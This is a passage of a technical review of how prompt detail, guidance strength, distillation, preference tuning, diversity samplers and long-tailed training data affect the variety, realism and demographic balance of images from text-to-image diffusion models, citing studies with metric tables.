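The obvious remedy is to put more detail in the prompt. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model caption real CC12M images at four levels of detail, with median lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 8 words. The study used 5,000 captions at each level and generated 20 images per caption. The table gives the Vendi score for those 20 images, which can be at most 20. "Match" is the share of details in the prompt that a question-answering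 model found in the image. For the expanded prompts, a language model wrote 20 versions of each caption, each about 30 words long, by adding plausible details.

| Median words | Stable Diffusion 1.5, variety | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, variety | 3.5 Large, match | 3.5 Large with expanded prompts, variety | 3.5 Large with expanded prompts, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 0.92 | 14.7 | 0.85 |
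| 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 0.84 | 12.1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 0.80 | 9.1 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.71 |

Longer captions made the images for any one prompt more alike. The images should be somewhat more alike, since "a brown dog on a beach" allows fewer pictures than "dog". People who compared sets of images from the shortest and longest captions also judged the set from the shortest captions to be more varied 79% of the time.

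Over the whole collection, however, precision, density and coverage against real images all tended to rise with caption length. Each detailed caption narrows the output, but it also describes a real picture, so thousands of them together carry much of the variety of real pictures, including variety that the model doesn't produce by default.

A language model can fill in details that a prompt leaves out, but the details it adds are an imperfect substitute for descriptions of real images. Expanding one-word captions this way raised variety above that of the matching real images and improved coverage in most cases. But precision and density fell, so more of the generated images lay far from real ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the language model can add its own stereotypes, for example by giving "a doctor" a particular gender before the image model starts.

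When prompts were made much longer, variety stopped falling at around 30 words for most models, but the images kept matching the prompts less closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were ignoring some of the extra instructions. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) also reports that variety drops markedly as prompts get more complex, but that the images still follow the prompts. Its experiments used newer models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-Krea-Dev, which may explain the disagreement.

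Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why short prompts are hard. They trained a small diffusion model on four clusters of points, labelled "white dog", "white cat", "black dog" and "black cat", and then asked it for "cat". The correct score for a general prompt g that covers specific prompts c₁, c₂ and so on is a weighted average of their scores:

s(x|g) = Σ wᵢ(x) s(x|cᵢ), where wᵢ(x) = p(x|cᵢ) / Σⱼ p(x|cⱼ)

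The weights depend on how probable the point x is under each specific prompt. A diffusion model learns the scores but not these probabilities. With a guidance strength of 3, the toy model put its "cats" between the white and black clusters. Their Vendi score was 1.03, compared with 1.43 without guidance and 1.82 for the training data. A model trained only on "dog", "cat", "white" and "black" did much better on "black dog".

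Developers now commonly train on long machine-written captions, so a one-word prompt may be unusual for a recent model. But real training sets also contain short captions, so the toy model is an extreme case.

### Naming a place

Adding a place to a prompt can make the output less realistic and less varied. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) tested five models from 2023 or earlier against GeoDE, a collection of photographs people took of everyday objects in six world regions. The test used 27 objects, with 180 photographs of each per region, and measured precision and coverage with Inception features.

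For prompts that named only the object, both scores were similar across regions. Adding a region to the prompt lowered both scores for nearly all the models, and Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to score below Europe and the Americas. The generated cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert settings, which are rare in the African photographs. One model drew stoves "in West Asia" as round basins full of burning coal.

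Naming a country instead of a region in the prompt raised coverage in most regions for all but one model. When prompts named African countries, the generated cars included saloons as well as SUVs, though still mostly in rural settings. The models could evidently generate a wider range of African cars than they did when the prompt said "Africa".

One of the main results changed when Hall and colleagues repeated the test with DollarStreet, a reference set whose photographers sought out poor and remote households. With this set, adding "in Africa" to the prompt improved the scores. Objects in GeoDE must fill at least a quarter of the frame, while DollarStreet shows more of the background and more low-income homes, so its photographs look more like the models' stereotyped images. Neither collection is a random sample of African life, so neither result establishes how well the models cover it.

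Later work from Meta has not resolved this. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) uses the same 27 objects and the same balanced version of GeoDE, so any quirks in that dataset also affect its results.

### Are newer models less varied?

Hall and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally covered the GeoDE photographs better than version 2.1 did. A difference like this could come from guidance strength alone. Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) accounted for this in *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* by running each model at many settings and keeping the best trade-offs, which form the Pareto front. A result is on this front if no other result is better on one measure without being worse on another.

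On COCO captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 produced the most varied images. Stable Diffusion XL followed prompts best. Its distilled version, XL-Turbo, had the highest precision, but its precision was only slightly higher than version 2.1's, and its recall was much lower. On GeoDE, version 1.5 was on the Pareto front for all six regions. XL did bring variety for Africa closer to that for Europe and the Americas, but most of this improvement disappeared in XL-Turbo.

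Astolfi and colleagues measured variety across all prompts and among images for the same prompt, and the two can differ sharply. PerCo, an image compression model that redraws a picture from a compact code and a caption, had the highest recall over the whole dataset because it reproduced many different photographs. But its redrawings of the same photograph varied less than any other model's.

Rassin and colleagues also found less variety in newer models using entropy, as did Zhang and colleagues using the Vendi score (see the table of prompt lengths). In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that Infinity, an autoregressive model, produced the equivalent of only about two different images out of 20. They also found images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to be closer overall to real ones than those from 3.5 Large, as measured by a version of FID that uses DINOv2 features. This fits the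 hypothesis in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that newer models have traded variety for realism.

The agreement is fairly strong evidence about open models up to 2024, but much of it comes from overlapping research groups at Meta and from tests of Stable Diffusion models. The cause is less certain. In *GRADE*, larger models produced less varied images (a correlation of −0.7 across 12 models), and models that more often failed to draw the requested object produced more varied ones (0.8). Architecture, training data and fine-tuning for attractive images changed along with size, and Rassin and colleagues make no causal claim.

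### Closed models in 2026

There is much less evidence on the commercial models that most people use. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as available in January 2026. Each model generated 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts, and an automatic classifier estimated the gender, race and age of the person shown.

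| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5, men | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, men |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The four prompts mean nearly the same thing, yet the share of men in OpenAI's images ranged from 27.5% to 99.2%. A test with only one of these prompts could have found a strong bias toward men or toward women. Google's model generated mostly women for all four.

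The classifier labelled 96.9% of the people in OpenAI's images and 95.9% of those in Google's as white. It found no Middle Eastern people in OpenAI's 1,600 images and no Black or Asian people in Google's 1,600. The average estimated age was 31.7 in OpenAI's images and 26.5 in Google's. The exact shares depend on one classifier, and direct measurements of skin colour showed darker and more varied tones in Google's images than in OpenAI's. But no plausible classifier error would make either set representative of the world's population.

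*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) includes a small test of GPT-image-1, an earlier OpenAI model, with 20 images for each of five occupations. The model drew men in 68.5% of the images, compared with 84.5% for several versions of Stable Diffusion. It drew men in 35% of the nurse images, but with only 20 images the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

These audits cover a few prompts about people and provide little evidence about objects, animals or places. OpenAI has since moved to Images 2.6. In closed models, a hidden step that rewrites the prompt could also cause a default.

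### When a kind of image never appears

A kind of image can be missing from a sample by chance. If it is absent from n independent images, we can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 images and 0.5% for the 600 images per concept in *GRADE*. The classifier found no Asian people in 1,600 of Google's images. Even if it was always right, this shows only that their average rate over those four prompts was probably below 0.2%. Balestri did not test prompts that asked for an Asian person.

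Asking for a kind of image by name is a much better test. If the model draws it, there is no support gap for that kind, although the model may still draw only a narrow range of examples. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to draw the kind but not connect it with the words in the prompt. Teotia and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was poor at drawing birds with closed wings when the prompt asked for them, but drew them for prompts that didn't mention wings. Flow-Int showed the same pattern with full refrigerators. With rare species, the model may also never have learned the name.

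To make a good case for a support gap, an auditor would need to try several wordings, generate many images from each, and then search for the missing image without relying on words, as Bau and colleagues did for GANs. Their method needs access to the network's internals, which developers of closed models don't give outsiders.

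## Experiments on guidance, distillation and preference tuning

Images from text-to-image models have become less varied since Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the models' size, training data, guidance and fine-tuning all changed over the same period. Experiments that change one of these and keep the rest fixed can show which of them reduces variety.

### Guidance sweeps

In a guidance sweep, researchers generate images from one model at several guidance strengths and score each batch. The earliest sweeps used classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier pushes each image towards its label during sampling. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) found that this raised precision and lowered recall. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) gives figures for ImageNet:

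| Classifier guidance strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Recall fell at every step. FID was best at 0.5, where recall had already dropped, because the images had also become more realistic.

Classifier-free guidance involves the same trade-off. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the method, reported its best FID with very weak guidance (γ of 1.1 or 1.3). The Inception Score, which mainly rewards images that a classifier recognises confidently, was best at γ of 5 or more. In *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026), raising γ from 1.20 to 5.73 in EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet model, worsened FID from 4.83 to 11.98. Precision rose from 0.793 to 0.825, while recall fell from 0.685 to 0.435. Recall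 also fell with DINOv2 features, from 0.784 to 0.485, so the drop does not depend on the Inception extractor.

The guidance strength that gives the best FID varies between models and samplers. *Read, Allocate, Route* (2026) tested strengths from 1 to 8 on a smaller ImageNet model, JiT-B/8, and got the best FID at 2.9. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) tested strengths from 1.5 to 5 on ImageNet, and precision rose and recall fell with every increase. FID was best at a strength of 3 with four sampling steps, but at 1.5 with eight. Images made in very few steps are rougher, so they gain more from strong guidance, although it reduces variety.

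Text-to-image models are usually run with much stronger guidance than best matches real images. Backour and colleagues tried 42 guidance strengths on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose published default is 4.5. Recall was best with no guidance (γ = 1), FID at 1.6, the DINOv2 version of FID at 2.4, and agreement with the prompt, as measured by CLIP, at 11.5.

The default may be high partly because people like the results. Backour and colleagues collected 1,458 votes from 41 people, who chose between two images made from the same caption and starting noise. The table compares five ways of applying guidance, with ratings on the scale used for chess players.

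| Guidance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FID | Precision | Recall | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily during sampling | 13.91 | 0.652 | 0.541 | 959 |
| On only at middle noise levels | 15.80 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 992 |
| Constant, γ = 4.14 | 20.15 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 1048 |
| Strongest midway, weak at both ends | 19.88 | 0.665 | 0.453 | 1054 |
| Fitted separately at each noise level | 20.13 | 0.667 | 0.440 | 1088 |

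The ratings are in the reverse order of recall. Neighbouring ratings are within the margin of error (about 40 points either way), but the top and bottom ratings clearly differ. A gap of 129 points means winning about 68% of comparisons. Voters compared single images and could not notice missing variety, so a developer who sets guidance by such votes will tend to choose a setting that reduces variety.

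### Limiting guidance, or replacing it

Theory suggests that guidance loses modes mainly at high noise, so turning it off there should bring them back. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested this first on a one-dimensional class with two modes and exact predictions. Guidance with γ = 6 at every noise level eliminated almost all of one mode, and turning it off at high noise restored both modes. On ImageNet, EDM2-XXL achieved its best FID with guidance at only 6 of the 32 sampling steps, all at middle noise levels.

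Kynkäänniemi and colleagues plotted precision against recall over a range of guidance strengths and found that the improvement in FID came mainly from higher recall, with little change in precision. FID alone could not have shown this, because more realistic images could also have improved it.

Backour and colleagues ran a related test on a small EDM2 model, turning guidance on in one window of noise levels at a time. Guidance made FID worse at high noise and improved it by 4% to 10% at lower noise. At high noise, the predictions with and without the label differ mostly because the label changes what the picture should contain. Guidance exaggerates this difference, which pushes images towards a stereotype of the class. At lower noise, the two predictions differ mostly in their errors.

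The benefit for variety is less consistent in text-to-image models. Jin and colleagues compared constant and middle-only guidance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 at γ = 9. With five sampling steps, middle-only guidance raised their variety score from 0.867 to 1.140. With 20 steps it barely changed the score, from 1.201 to 1.202, although FID improved from 29.1 to 25.4. Their own schedule, which is strongest midway, had a higher variety score, 1.231. In the test by Backour and colleagues, however, that schedule gave about the same recall as constant guidance.

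Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) proposed another remedy, autoguidance, in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. It pushes away from the prediction of a smaller, less-trained version of the model given the same label, instead of from a prediction made without a label. Both versions are trained to reproduce the same distribution, so the difference between their predictions should reflect the weaker model's larger errors, with no extra push towards typical examples of the class. The table gives FID on ImageNet, with each method tuned separately.

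| Model | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Middle noise levels only | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S (small) | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL (largest) | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

Karras and colleagues did not measure recall, but Backour and colleagues measured it for EDM2-XXL at the guidance strengths tuned for FID. Recall was 0.737 with autoguidance and 0.685 with classifier-free guidance, or 0.836 and 0.784 when computed with DINOv2 features. Autoguidance fails differently from classifier-free guidance when it is too strong. At γ = 9.45, recall was still 0.766, but precision had dropped to 0.432. That recall figure is probably too high, because isolated bad images can inflate it.

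Autoguidance needs a weaker version of the model, and developers of large text-to-image models rarely release one. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes getting the weaker prediction from the main model by randomly switching off parts of its network. Karras and colleagues had found that artificially damaging the main model did not produce a useful guide, so this method needs strong evidence.

Backour and colleagues also explain differently how guidance reduces variety. A trained network makes similar errors on similar noisy images, and guidance magnifies the difference between two such predictions. Guidance then pushes samples that start close together in the same direction, so they end up in the same mode. To test this, they built an artificial distribution from 1,000 ImageNet pictures and sampled it using exact predictions plus shared random errors. They set how widely the errors were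 shared to match measurements from EDM2 models. The samples were still plausible under the true distribution, but they achieved only 47% of the coverage of real samples.

### Pass@k

Measuring recall requires a reference set, which most prompts lack. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used pass@k, a measure borrowed from tests of code-writing models. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent images for a prompt passes an automatic check, averaged over prompts. If each image for a prompt passes with probability q, the value for that prompt is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

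Suppose one model always solves 60% of the prompts and never solves the rest. Its pass@k is 0.60 however many images it makes. Another model succeeds 40% of the time on every prompt, so its pass@k is 0.40 with one image, 0.64 with two and 0.87 with four. Most benchmarks use a single image per prompt and would rank the first model higher, although it always fails on two fifths of the prompts. When a check gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, Wang and colleagues use best-of-k, the expected highest score among k images.

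The first experiment tested the measure on guidance, because guidance's effect on variety was already known. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated 256 images for each prompt in GenEval2, a benchmark that checks objects, attributes and relations. With one image per prompt, a guidance scale of γ = 7 scored best. With a few more images per prompt, γ = 3.5 overtook it and stayed ahead, and with enough images even the unguided model overtook γ = 7. Strong guidance increased both the number of prompts that the model solved reliably and the number that it never solved in 256 attempts.

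In five of six combinations of model and benchmark, γ = 7 left more prompts completely unsolved than no guidance did. Moderate guidance sometimes helped. For FLUX.1-dev on GenEval2, γ = 3.5 was best at every number of images tested. An unsolved prompt is not necessarily a lost mode, because very strong guidance also distorts images, and the checker may reject a distorted picture of a mode that the model still produces.

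### Distilled models and their teachers

Wang and colleagues compared five fast distilled models, or students, with their slower teachers on four benchmarks, again with 256 images per prompt. With one image per prompt, every student beat its teacher. As the number of images grew, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. All four exceptions involved LCM-SDXL, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL.

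The table shows results on GenAI-Bench, counting an image as a success if the checker scores it at 0.8 or more.

| Teacher and student | Images per prompt at which the teacher overtakes | Teacher's lead at 256 images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image and Lightning | 4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Turbo | 8 | 6.3 |
| Sana and Sana-Sprint | 8 | 6.3 |
| Z-Image and Turbo | 8 | 10.8 |
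| Stable Diffusion XL and LCM-SDXL | 256 | 0.4 |

The largest gap was on GenEval2, where Z-Image failed on 1.1% of prompts in 256 attempts and its Turbo version failed on 16.8%. The crossover points depend on the success threshold. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Sana overtook their students only near the end of the range.

A checker that occasionally passes a wrong image could distort the results, because 256 attempts give it many chances to do so. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by pairing images with the wrong prompts. The GenEval2 checker passed 1 of 3,200 pairs, and the GenAI-Bench checker passed none of 2,108. When they required two successes per prompt instead of one, the four clear crossovers on GenAI-Bench still occurred, but at twice as many images. LCM-SDXL stayed ahead of its teacher throughout. False passes are therefore unlikely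 to explain the gaps.

Success under a checker is only a proxy for coverage. A model that repeated one correct image for each prompt would score 1 at every k. The checker tests whether each image contains a couch and a horse, not whether the couches differ from image to image. A teacher may also gain from extra attempts because its mistakes vary, even if its correct images are as uniform as the student's. And a prompt with no successes in 256 attempts may still have a success rate of about 1%.

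Wang and colleagues measured variety directly by generating 100 images each from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its distilled Turbo version, using three prompts. Both models always solved these prompts, so mistakes cannot explain differences in variety. The average CLIP distance between Large's images was 2.5 to 3.4 times that between Turbo's. Three prompts is a small sample, but the result agrees with the low recall that Astolfi and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo.

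### Which kind of distillation narrows the output

Distillation by distribution matching compares the student's finished images with the teacher's distribution, usually through a reverse KL divergence, which penalises missing modes only lightly. In consistency training, the student learns to predict the same final image from different points along one of the teacher's sampling paths. Each starting noise has its own target, so a student that mapped every noise to the same few images would have a large training error.

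The five pairs differ in too many ways to isolate this factor. Wang and colleagues therefore distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into four-step students of identical design, using the same million images and three training objectives:

- **DMD2** combines distribution matching with a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones.
- **ADD** uses a discriminator but no distribution matching.
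- **MeanFlow** trains the student to predict the teacher's average velocity over a stretch of the sampling path. Wang and colleagues count it as a consistency-style method.

All three students used the same guidance setting, 3.5, and generated 128 images for each GenEval2 prompt. By the end of training, DMD2 and ADD both did better than the teacher with few images per prompt but worse with many. ADD, for example, was ahead with up to 16 images but behind at 32. MeanFlow stayed ahead of the teacher throughout.

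Measurements during training suggest that differences in variety explain this. DMD2's best-of-64 score rose at first and then fell, while its images for each prompt grew more alike in CLIP features. ADD's images were much less varied than the teacher's from early on. MeanFlow's variety barely changed as its scores improved.

Strong guidance made DMD2's decline worse, and at a guidance setting of 7, DMD2 ended more than 11 points behind the teacher at 64 images. But the decline also occurred at a setting of 1, so guidance cannot be the whole cause. The comparison between students is more reliable than the one with the teacher, because the teacher ran without classifier-free guidance. The experiment covered only one teacher and one benchmark.

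LCM-SDXL, which was developed with consistency training, fits the pattern. Sana-Sprint combines consistency training with a discriminator and fell behind its teacher in coverage, which suggests that adding a discriminator can undo the benefit. Few-step generation therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, although several popular fast models have narrower output than their teachers. Wang and colleagues saw a similar split in fast video generators.

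### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Many developers also tune their models on human preferences. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model generates images, a reward model trained on people's choices scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. A penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model, limits how much the model changes.

The best solution to this objective multiplies each image's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model draws two kinds of dog equally often, and the reward model scores one kind 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the favoured kind's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and after rescaling its share rises from 50% to 88%. The penalty does little to protect rare modes, because it too is a reverse KL divergence. Dropping a mode that made up 10%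 of the original output adds only about 0.105β to the penalty.

Real training may stop far short of this solution, so we need experiments to find out how much variety is lost in practice. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) measured variety before and after tuning. They began with an artificial model that has nine modes of unequal frequency. When they rewarded one mode, the output concentrated on it, as the theory predicts.

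Their own method, MultiMaxPO, rewards sets of images. For each mode on a chosen list, it takes the highest score of any image in the set, then adds up these scores. The first good example of a mode therefore adds a lot to the reward, and further examples add almost nothing. If a mode has probability q, a small increase in q raises the chance that the mode appears in a set of k images by k(1 − q)^(k−1) times as much. With sets of eight, that multiplier is 3.8 for a mode at 10% and almost zero for one at 90%. In the artificial test, the rarest mode rose from 1% to 11%, which increases its chance of appearing among 12 images from 11% to 75%.

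Onoda and colleagues next trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to vary the perceived race of people in pictures of occupations. They compared MultiMaxPO with GRPO, a standard method that rates each image on its own and reinforces those that score above the average for their prompt. The fairness score in the table is 1 when five categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears. Training did not use the test prompts or the last two evaluators.

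| Version of the model | CLIP (used in training) | Vision-language model | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| GRPO, images scored singly | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| GRPO, rewards based on category counts | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

The score from PickScore, the model that predicts human preferences, rose slightly with MultiMaxPO, from 0.784 to 0.793, so the extra variety did not measurably reduce quality. The fairness gains were smaller on FLUX.1-dev, at 0.07 to 0.19. In a separate test with rewards for seven colours, the average best score for each colour among 12 images rose from 0.236 to 0.370 with MultiMaxPO and fell to 0.227 with GRPO.

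These results show that reinforcement learning can widen a model's output when the reward favours variety. They don't measure how much ordinary preference tuning narrows output, because the GRPO versions were also trained on the category or colour rewards. The argument that it does narrow output still relies mostly on the theory and the nine-mode test. Splitting output equally between categories is also a different goal from matching the real distribution, and the method can only help with modes that someone has listed.

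### Samplers that spread images out

The last group of experiments changes how the images in a batch relate to each other, without changing the trained network. Normally each image starts from its own random noise, so a batch of five can easily contain five versions of the most common mode.

In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) adjust the starting noise before sampling. Their method, DetNO, uses the network to make a rough one-step prediction of each final image and builds a table of similarities between these predictions. It then changes the noise to increase the table's determinant. For two images with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical images and 1 for unrelated ones. In larger batches, the determinant is also close to zero when one image's features are nearly a combination of the others', a redundancy that pairwise comparisons can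 miss. A second term keeps each prediction near its original. Ordinary sampling then generates the images from the adjusted noise.

Lee and colleagues tested this on points arranged in two rings of eight modes each, with 80% of the data in the inner ring. Classifier-free guidance produced only the inner ring. An earlier method that pushes pairs of predictions apart reached the outer modes but reduced the inner ring to four distorted modes. DetNO covered all 16. It also increased the variety within batches from Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3, as measured by the Vendi score.

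Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching*, instead push images apart throughout sampling. Pushing too hard produces unrealistic images, so they use the score, which points towards more probable images, to weaken or remove any part of the push that points towards less probable ones.

A batch that has been spread out no longer reflects how often the model produces each mode, so Liu and colleagues correct for this with weights. Suppose a model makes a common kind of image 90% of the time and a rare kind 10% of the time, and the joint sampler makes them equally often. The common images get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the rare ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If people rate the common kind 8 and the rare kind 2, the plain average of the batch is 5, but the weighted average is 7.4, which matches the average for the model's usual output.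 The weights are hard to compute for real models, so Liu and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate them.

When a different sampler recovers a mode from an unchanged network, the network must already have been able to generate it. The mode was underrepresented and can be recovered without new training images. The same applies to images that return with weaker guidance.

The conclusion is less certain when a method searches for its starting noise, because the search can find noise that random sampling would almost never produce. In the earlier example of a class split 90/10, with γ at 3, the rare subtype appeared only when the noise was more than 2.22 standard deviations to one side. If the threshold were six standard deviations, the subtype would appear in about one in a billion images. A search could still find it, but it would be a support gap for anyone sampling at random.

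## Rare classes, species and diseases

A generator may lack a rare kind of image because it never learned what that kind looks like, or because it learned this but seldom produces such images. The first problem takes more training and often new images to fix, while a better sampler can fix the second.

Real image collections are usually long-tailed, meaning that a few classes hold most of the images and many hold very few. *TaxaAdapter* (2026), which presents a method for generating images of species, notes that many of the more than 10 million species on Earth have only a handful of curated photographs.

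### Making a class rare on purpose

To study long-tailed data under controlled conditions, researchers take a balanced dataset and throw most of it away. With C classes numbered from 0, class i keeps

n_i = N ρ^(i/(C − 1))

images, where N is the size of the largest class and ρ is the ratio of the smallest class to the largest. For CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.01, this leaves 5,000 aeroplanes, 645 deer and 50 trucks, out of 12,406 images in all. The same ratio leaves 5 images in the smallest class of CIFAR-100 and 13 in the smallest class of ImageNet. The thinned datasets are known as CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT.

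Researchers can make a class such as trucks rare by discarding most of its photographs. They then train a generator on the remaining images and usually compare its output with a balanced set of real images, as *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling* (2025) describes. The discarded photographs show what the generator is missing.

A generator can be tested against a balanced or an imbalanced reference set. One that makes one truck for every 100 aeroplanes matches the class frequencies of CIFAR-10-LT exactly, so *Reweighted Flow Matching via Unbalanced OT for Label-free Long-tailed Generation* (2025) tests generators mainly against an imbalanced set. Its baseline flow-matching model still had a recall of only 0.29 on both CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT.

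Rangwani (2024), in *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, found that GANs trained on such data either collapsed or left out classes, and that one remedy for the collapse made GANs confuse classes on large datasets.

Diffusion models also do worse on rare classes. In *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on long-tailed versions of TinyImageNet (200 classes of small pictures) and Places (365 kinds of scene). They calculated FID separately for the largest, middle and smallest third of the classes.

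| | Largest classes | Middle classes | Smallest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | about 80% | about 17% | about 3% |
| FID, TinyImageNet-LT | 21.3 | 33.3 | 40.1 |
| FID, Places-LT | 19.3 | 20.3 | 23.7 |

Some classes may be harder to generate than others. A model trained on the full, balanced TinyImageNet had an FID of 25.6 on the same smallest classes, so removing training images accounts for about 14.5 points of the 40.1. FID combines realism and variety, so these figures don't show whether images of rare classes look wrong or too much alike, though experiments on the causes suggest that both happen.

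### Borrowed features

*CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) studies feature borrowing, in which generated images of a rare class take on features of frequent ones. For example, one earlier method produced tulips as small flowers surrounded by grass, much like the backgrounds of the frequent animal classes.

Rodriguez and colleagues base their explanation on the bottleneck of the diffusion network, where the network compresses each noisy image into a short vector before rebuilding it. On average, a training batch of 128 images from CIFAR-10-LT contains about 52 aeroplanes, while a truck appears only once every two batches, so frequent classes drive most of the changes to the network. The researchers passed real images through trained networks and plotted the bottleneck vectors in two dimensions. The classes formed moderately separate clusters after balanced training, but after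 imbalanced training the clusters for rare classes lay inside those for frequent ones.

A shortage of images could have caused this borrowing even without an imbalance between classes. To check, the researchers trained models on balanced sets with 100 to 5,000 images per class. With fewer images, the vectors scattered instead of settling inside another class's cluster. With 50 images per class, the model produced near-copies of its training photographs, differing at most by a mirror flip. The researchers concluded that relative imbalance causes borrowing, beyond any effect of having few images.

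The evidence for this is suggestive but mostly visual, because the overlap was plotted in several ways but not measured. The control also changed the dataset's size as well as its balance. It had only 500 images (ten classes of 50), compared with 12,406 in CIFAR-10-LT.

The remedy adds a training loss that pulls bottleneck vectors of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, mainly at low noise. Recall rose from 0.52 to 0.59 on CIFAR-10-LT and from 0.50 to 0.59 on CIFAR-100-LT. The loss also improved FID on the balanced datasets, from 3.84 to 3.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.91 to 2.86 on CIFAR-100. Some of the benefit is therefore unrelated to imbalance, so the remedy's success is weaker evidence for the explanation.

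At ρ = 0.001, which leaves about five truck images, the standard model's FID more than doubled, from 6.17 to 13.05, but its recall stayed almost the same, at 0.53. Recall over the whole dataset is evidently a poor guide to the rarest classes. The remedy lowered the FID for trucks by about 12%.

### Copies of the few training images

Chen and colleagues also found copying in CIFAR-100-LT, an imbalanced dataset whose smallest class, worms, has five training images. When they plotted generated worms with real ones from the full dataset, most of the standard model's worms clustered around those five images. Among 1,000 generated images, the ones closest to one training photograph repeatedly reproduced its vertical worm.

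Memorisation like this can hide a lack of variety. Near-copies of photographs look realistic, and a classifier will label them as worms. If the five training images were the reference set, coverage would be perfect, much as near-copies of real scans inflated coverage in *M3-Score*. The lack of variety appears only when the generated images are compared with photographs of worms that were not in the training set.

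Chen and colleagues add two losses to counter this. One pushes the network's internal vectors for different images apart when it runs without a label. The other is

(t/T) ‖ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)‖²

where ε(x_t, c) is the noise that the network predicts with the label c, ε(x_t) is its prediction without a label, and t/T rises from 0 to 1 with the noise level. This makes the two predictions similar at high noise. Pictures of different classes that start from the same noise have similar coarse layouts in the early steps, so a rare class can use layouts learned from frequent ones. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the very difference that this loss shrinks, so the loss should also limit what guidance can distort at high noise.

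*CORAL* separates the classes, while this method makes them share. The two are compatible because they act mostly at different noise levels. Sharing happens early, when the layout forms, and separation happens late, when details such as petals and wheels appear.

### What the remedies recover

Chen and colleagues also trained standard models on the full, balanced datasets, so one can calculate how much of the damage their method repairs. The table gives FID for the rare classes.

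| Dataset | Standard training, long-tailed data | Their method, long-tailed data | Standard training, balanced data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.25 | 10.03 | 6.27 | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.45 | 16.35 | 8.97 | 13% |
| TinyImageNet | 40.1 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 67% |

The result on TinyImageNet looks much better largely because of oversampling, a simpler step that Chen and colleagues used there but not on the CIFAR datasets. Oversampling shows the network its rare classes more often. On its own, it lowered FID for the rare classes from 40.1 to 33.6, while the two losses alone lowered it to 37.9. Oversampling closed 45% of the gap without adding any new images, so ordinary training had failed to use much of what the few images contained.

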